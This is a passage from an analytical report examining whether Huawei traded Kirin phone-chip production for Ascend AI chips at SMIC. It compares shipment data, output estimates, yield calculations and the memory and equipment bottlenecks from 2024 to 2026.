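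The dates of TSMC's deliveries are vaguer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei acquired the wafers between 2023 and 2025, although TSMC says it stopped deliveries in October 2024. Bloomberg, citing CSET, reported that the 910B was seen in servers as early as 2022, and the Chinese company iFlytek unveiled a server with the chip in August 2023. Huawei therefore had some 910Bs at least a year before SMIC's ramp. TSMC is the obvious source for most of them, but no public record shows how many dies had arrived by February 2024. Huawei had good reason to push SMIC for more if deliveries were still small then, but it is harder to see why it would have held back its best-selling phone if they were already large.

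Another possibility is that the sources used "Ascend" to mean more than the 910B. Huawei also gives the name to smaller chips, and the MDC 810 driving computer, which two other sources linked to the same bottleneck, contains an Ascend of some kind. Kurnalsalts also photographed an Ascend 610, which has eight cores of the kind used in the original 910, which has 32. Tom's Hardware guessed that the 610 was meant for devices outside data centres and that SMIC made it. If a chip like this shared a line with the Kirin, the sources could have been right about the shared facility even if SMIC made no 910Bs. But they linked the demand for Ascends to a government drive for more computing power, which means data centres, and a small chip for cars would not have met that demand. This possibility could explain the MDC 810's troubles, but it is unlikely to explain a decision to put AI chips ahead of phones.

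The sources may also have known only some of the facts. Anyone buying banned dies through an intermediary has good reason to tell few people. A person who worked with SMIC, or who planned phone production at Huawei, could have seen Ascend wafers on SMIC's schedule and assumed that every Ascend came from there. CSET made much the same assumption from Huawei's documents. Such a source would be right that the two chips competed for one production line but would overestimate how much Huawei's AI business depended on it. This explanation fits well with a small, wasteful run of Ascends at SMIC, and the two together explain more of the evidence than either does alone.

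## How many chips were made, and what limited the supply

If Huawei gave up many phone chips to make Ascend AI chips in early 2024, it should have had fewer phones to sell a few months later. Several research firms estimate phone shipments every quarter, so outsiders can look for a shortfall in those estimates.

### Phone shipments in 2024

The table lists Huawei's main launches and its phone shipments in mainland China, in millions, as estimated by the market research firm Canalys.

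| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | Launches in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8 | 11.7 | 70% | None (Mate 60 and Nova 12 came out in 2023) |
| Second | 7.5 | 10.6 | 41% | Pura 70, in April |
| Third | 8.7 | 10.8 | 24% | Mate XT, a folding phone, in September |
| Fourth | 10.4 | 12.9 | 24% | Mate 70 |
| Full year | 33.5 | 46.0 | 37% | |

Huawei's first-quarter phone shipments show no sign of a production cut. The company shipped 13% more phones than in the previous quarter, while the Chinese market as a whole shrank by 8%. Toby Zhu, an analyst at Canalys, wrote in April that the Mate 60's "production and supply shortage" had improved during the quarter. His comment supports Reuters' sources on the shortage, but it also means supply was improving around the time they said Huawei had slowed production.

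A wafer takes months to become a phone, however, so a cut made in January would show up later. In Canalys' *Local vendors dominate top five for first time* (2024), Huawei dropped from first place to fourth in the second quarter. Its shipments fell 9% from the first quarter, despite the new Pura 70, in a market that grew 4%. Canalys' figures show they barely recovered in the third quarter. At its first-quarter pace, Huawei would have shipped 2 million more phones over those two quarters. At the yields estimated earlier, the wafers for those phones' chips could have produced roughly 77,000 to 105,000 good Ascend dies. This dip is the strongest sign of a production cut in the data, but it could also reflect the age of the Mate 60, which was almost a year old by then. TechInsights' *Huawei Delivered Record-High Smartphone Revenue and ASP in Q2 2024* attributes the second quarter's growth partly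 to "eased supply constraints", whereas a production cut would have tightened supply.

Sales figures alone can't show whether Huawei cut production of phone chips. They measure supply when a phone is sold out, but demand when shops have unsold stock. Canalys counts the phones Huawei delivers to shops and distributors, and that number can rise while unsold phones pile up. Huawei could also have hidden a cut for a quarter or two by using up a reserve of finished Kirin chips. A total for all models could keep growing even while Huawei made fewer Mate 60s.

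Counterpoint Research (2024), which tracks sales instead of deliveries, found growth of 69.7% in the first quarter and 44.5% in the second. Both figures are close to Canalys', so shops were probably not building up large stocks. The firms disagreed more about the third quarter, when Fortune (2024) reported an estimate of 42% growth from the research firm IDC, against Canalys' 24%. If both started from the same base, their estimates differed by about 1.6 million phones, almost as many as the whole dip.

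The month-long waits that Potkin and Zhu described suggest that supply limited sales in early 2024. If so, supply was growing along with shipments. Huawei could still have "slowed" production compared with its reported plan to sell 60 million phones that year. Canalys counted 46.0 million Huawei phones shipped in China, and TechInsights put China's share of Huawei's shipments at 89% in the second quarter. If that share held all year, Huawei shipped about 52 million phones worldwide, 8 million short of the plan. But weak demand could also explain the shortfall.

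Huawei had a clearer setback at the end of the year. TechInsights' *Huawei’s Smartphone ASP Declined After Four Strong Quarters* puts its worldwide growth in the fourth quarter at only 10% and attributes a drop in its average smartphone price partly to the late launch of the Mate 70. That delay fits The Information's report that Huawei and SMIC had missed their target for processors before the launch, but the delay came too late to be a sign of the decision Reuters reported in February.

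### Counting the Ascends

Estimates of Ascend output differ by as much as a factor of four, partly because they count different things. TrendForce (2025) cited the Financial Times' figures for 2024 and Huawei's plan for 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated shipments from their supply model at SemiAnalysis. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, gave Congress a much lower number, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports a forecast by the bank Mizuho. In September 2025 people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg its production targets, counted in dies, in a story that Gulf News republished as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI calculated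 its totals from the supply of memory.

| Year | Estimate | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | 910Bs produced |
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues | Chips shipped, with TSMC or SMIC dies |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Kessler | Production capacity |
| 2025 | 400,000 | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Planned production |
| 2025 | 700,000 | Mizuho, via TechNode | Forecast shipments |
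| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Forecast shipments, with TSMC or SMIC dies |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI | Chips produced, many with TSMC dies |
| 2025 | Up to 1 million dies | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Dies, including stock |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | Planned dies, including stock |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Chips produced, by all memory sources |

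The Financial Times' sources may have counted only chips with SMIC dies in their 2024 figure, since they were describing a production line and its yield. TSMC's dies would then account for the remaining 307,000 or so in SemiAnalysis's total. At a 20% yield, SMIC would have needed 12,500 wafers to make 200,000 good dies. That is a plausible 2,100 or so a month in the second half of the year, when SemiAnalysis says SMIC's ramp began. But SMIC would then have made 39% of the year's dies, and laboratories opening five of those chips at random would have had an 8% chance of finding only TSMC dies. The Financial Times' figure could also be too low.

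Kessler's figure for 2025 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. A repost titled *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him more fully, as saying that "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". "Capacity" could exclude dies that TSMC had made earlier, which alone were enough for hundreds of thousands of chips. But Kessler also expected Huawei to deliver "most or all of that" within China, which suggests he meant its whole output. The coverage of the hearing doesn't explain how he reached the figure. Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark".

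SemiAnalysis's own estimate of what SMIC could make also has problems. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to produce about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At a 20% yield, that would take 13,000 wafers a month, about two thirds of the 7-nanometre output CSIS reported early that year. Yet the same article says Ascends took a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity, so SemiAnalysis must have assumed a better yield, a much larger production line or both. The article also says Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 with enough memory, well below the almost 1.5 million those dies imply.

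The other figures for 2025 are close on the total number of chips and differ mainly on the mix. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year and had reserved about 100,000 more for its cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. Those chips need 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, Huawei's total was 700,000 chips, the same as Mizuho's forecast and 13% below SemiAnalysis's. SemiAnalysis counted 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many as Bloomberg's sources did. The most plausible estimate for 2025 is therefore 700,000 to 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure adds little support for the upper end because it relies on SemiAnalysis's count of imported memory.

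In December 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The letter cited a report that officials had considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity when making that decision.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. But half of that figure is a reported company plan for 750,000 units of the new Ascend 950PR chip. By autumn that plan looked ambitious. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the 950PR was on sale but not yet in large volumes, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). He expected the related 950DT to ship in volume only around the end of the year or early in 2027. Bloomberg's sources had described a much smaller plan for 2026, with 600,000 910Cs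 and 100,000 of a new four-die chip. That plan would use 1.6 million dies to make 700,000 chips.

### From machines to memory

In February 2024 the bottleneck was the production of dies. CSIS found that late that year SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced plants in Shanghai, including wafers for 14-nanometre chips as well as finer ones. But it was short of the American machines used between lithography steps to deposit thin films, etch the printed pattern into them, and inspect and measure the wafers. This shortage limited SMIC to 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. The low volume also slowed improvement, because engineers learn to raise yield by running wafers.

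SMIC solved much of this problem by getting machines from other Chinese plants. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools legally after telling the suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres and had no ties to Huawei. They did not have enough customers to use all the tools. According to CSIS's sources, they agreed to sell equipment to SMIC in late 2024, and more came from Huawei's factory in Dongguan. SMIC then aimed for 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues put its capacity for 7-nanometre and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by then, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

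With that growth, by the end of 2025 Huawei no longer had to give up phones to make several hundred thousand Ascends a year. A line of 20,000 wafers a month could only just supply 60 million phones and 500,000 Ascends a year. On a line of 45,000, the same number of phones would leave at least 28,000 wafers a month, enough for about 450,000 good 910B dies each month even at a 20% yield. Ascends could never use all of that capacity, because Huawei also needs chips for laptops, servers and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

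Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that phone chips made "better business sense", which implies that phones kept most of the capacity and counts against a large shift to Ascends. But they were describing 2025, and Huawei could have favoured Ascends for a few months in early 2024 and then stopped. Patel and colleagues also saw a strategic reason to favour AI chips. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have their chips made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if Huawei made fewer, whereas it has no such legal source of advanced AI chips.

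Once SMIC had more machines, the main limit became high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's compute die and feeds it data quickly. Each 910C needs eight stacks. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced restrictions on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, bringing China's total from all suppliers to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Because the restrictions came ten months after the Reuters report, they can't explain the shortage it described.

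SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out around the end of 2025. It forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would then produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With unlimited memory, more than 5 million could be made. Patel and colleagues also noted that Beijing's requests in trade talks included looser rules on HBM but not access to TSMC or lithography machines, so Beijing probably regards memory as the tightest constraint.

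Epoch AI's model does not show the predicted collapse in 2026, partly because Huawei designed the 950PR to do without HBM. The chip probably uses memory closer to the kind found in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity, and it has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes its input, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI estimates, 750,000 are 950PRs, 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 are 950DTs. Only 240,000 of the 950DTs use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch AI describes its smuggling estimate as highly speculative.

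Prices also suggest a shortage of memory, though not only of HBM. According to 虎嗅网, Reuters reported in September 2026 that quotes for the 950DT had risen 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, and linked price rises to the cost of HBM. But the price of the 950PR had also risen, from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000. If Epoch AI is right that the 950PR has no HBM, its price must have risen because of more expensive memory of other kinds, strong demand or a shortage of dies.

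Packaging also limited supply. Bloomberg's sources said the difficulty of putting two dies into one 910C partly explained a persistent shortage, which let the rival designer Cambricon win customers. They also blamed disappointing yields, so die production was still a problem in September 2025.

### The competition for wafers in 2026

Huawei's newest phone and AI chips still compete for the same kind of wafer. SMIC makes both the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 on N+3, which packs transistors more densely than N+2. TechInsights doubts that N+3 suits large AI chips. Huawei seems to have had the same concern, since the 950's two compute dies are about 400 mm² each, compared with about 665 mm² for each of the 910C's two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield because it could no longer count on dies from TSMC.

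A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, and 38% of them would work at the defect density that gives the 910B a 20% yield. One wafer would then supply 27 Ascend 950s, compared with eight 910Cs, before any packaging losses. The table compares each AI chip with a phone chip of 137 mm², the size of the Kirin 9020, assuming the same defect density for both.

| AI chip | Defects per cm² | AI chips per wafer | Phone chips given up for each |
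|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 8 | 41 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.24 | 27 | 12 |
| Ascend 950 | 0.48 | 10 | 23 |

The last row allows for more defects because N+3 is newer and harder to make than N+2, and no reliable figure for its defects is public. Even with twice as many defects, Huawei would give up about half as many phone chips to make an Ascend 950 as it did to make a 910C.

Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Making their dies would take 3,300 wafers a month at the lower defect density and 8,600 at the higher one, or 6% to 14% of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. Phones probably take more. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. At 300 to 420 good chips per wafer, that averages 6,000 to 9,000 wafers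 a month over three years. SemiAnalysis's capacity figure covers several processes, which weakens this comparison. If SMIC can use only a small part of that capacity for N+3, the newest phone and AI chips could be competing for wafers much more than the totals suggest.

Huawei's next phone chips may need more silicon too. In 2026 the company began stacking two layers of logic in its Kirin chips, a method it calls LogicFolding, and reported 54% more transistors per square millimetre of chip footprint. If both layers covered the whole footprint, the same number of transistors would need up to 30% more wafer area. The first chip folds only part of its logic, so the real increase should be smaller. Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend chip until 2030.

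On 29 September 2026 a reporter asked Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, how the company divides advanced chips between phones and AI. Yu replied that China's advanced capacity still could not keep up with demand and that Ascend AI chips needed it too, according to 虎嗅网. He said Huawei's plans set out how many chips its phones needed and that supply, though tight, broadly covered current phone shipments. Yu had a commercial reason to reassure phone buyers, and he was not talking about 2024. But he said publicly what Reuters' sources had said anonymously, that phones and Ascend chips depend on the same scarce capacity.

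Huawei is shorter of AI chips than of phone chips. In September, it admitted that the supply of its Ascend AI chips fell far short of domestic demand, and Xu urged suppliers to work faster and make more (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). If phones have roughly the chips they need while AI customers wait, Huawei isn't giving up phone chips on a large scale to make AI chips in 2026.

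Huawei's own factories could eventually ease the shortage. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that plants they believe Huawei owns could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. But as of September 2025, SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips in China, and a year later Yu still described capacity as tight.
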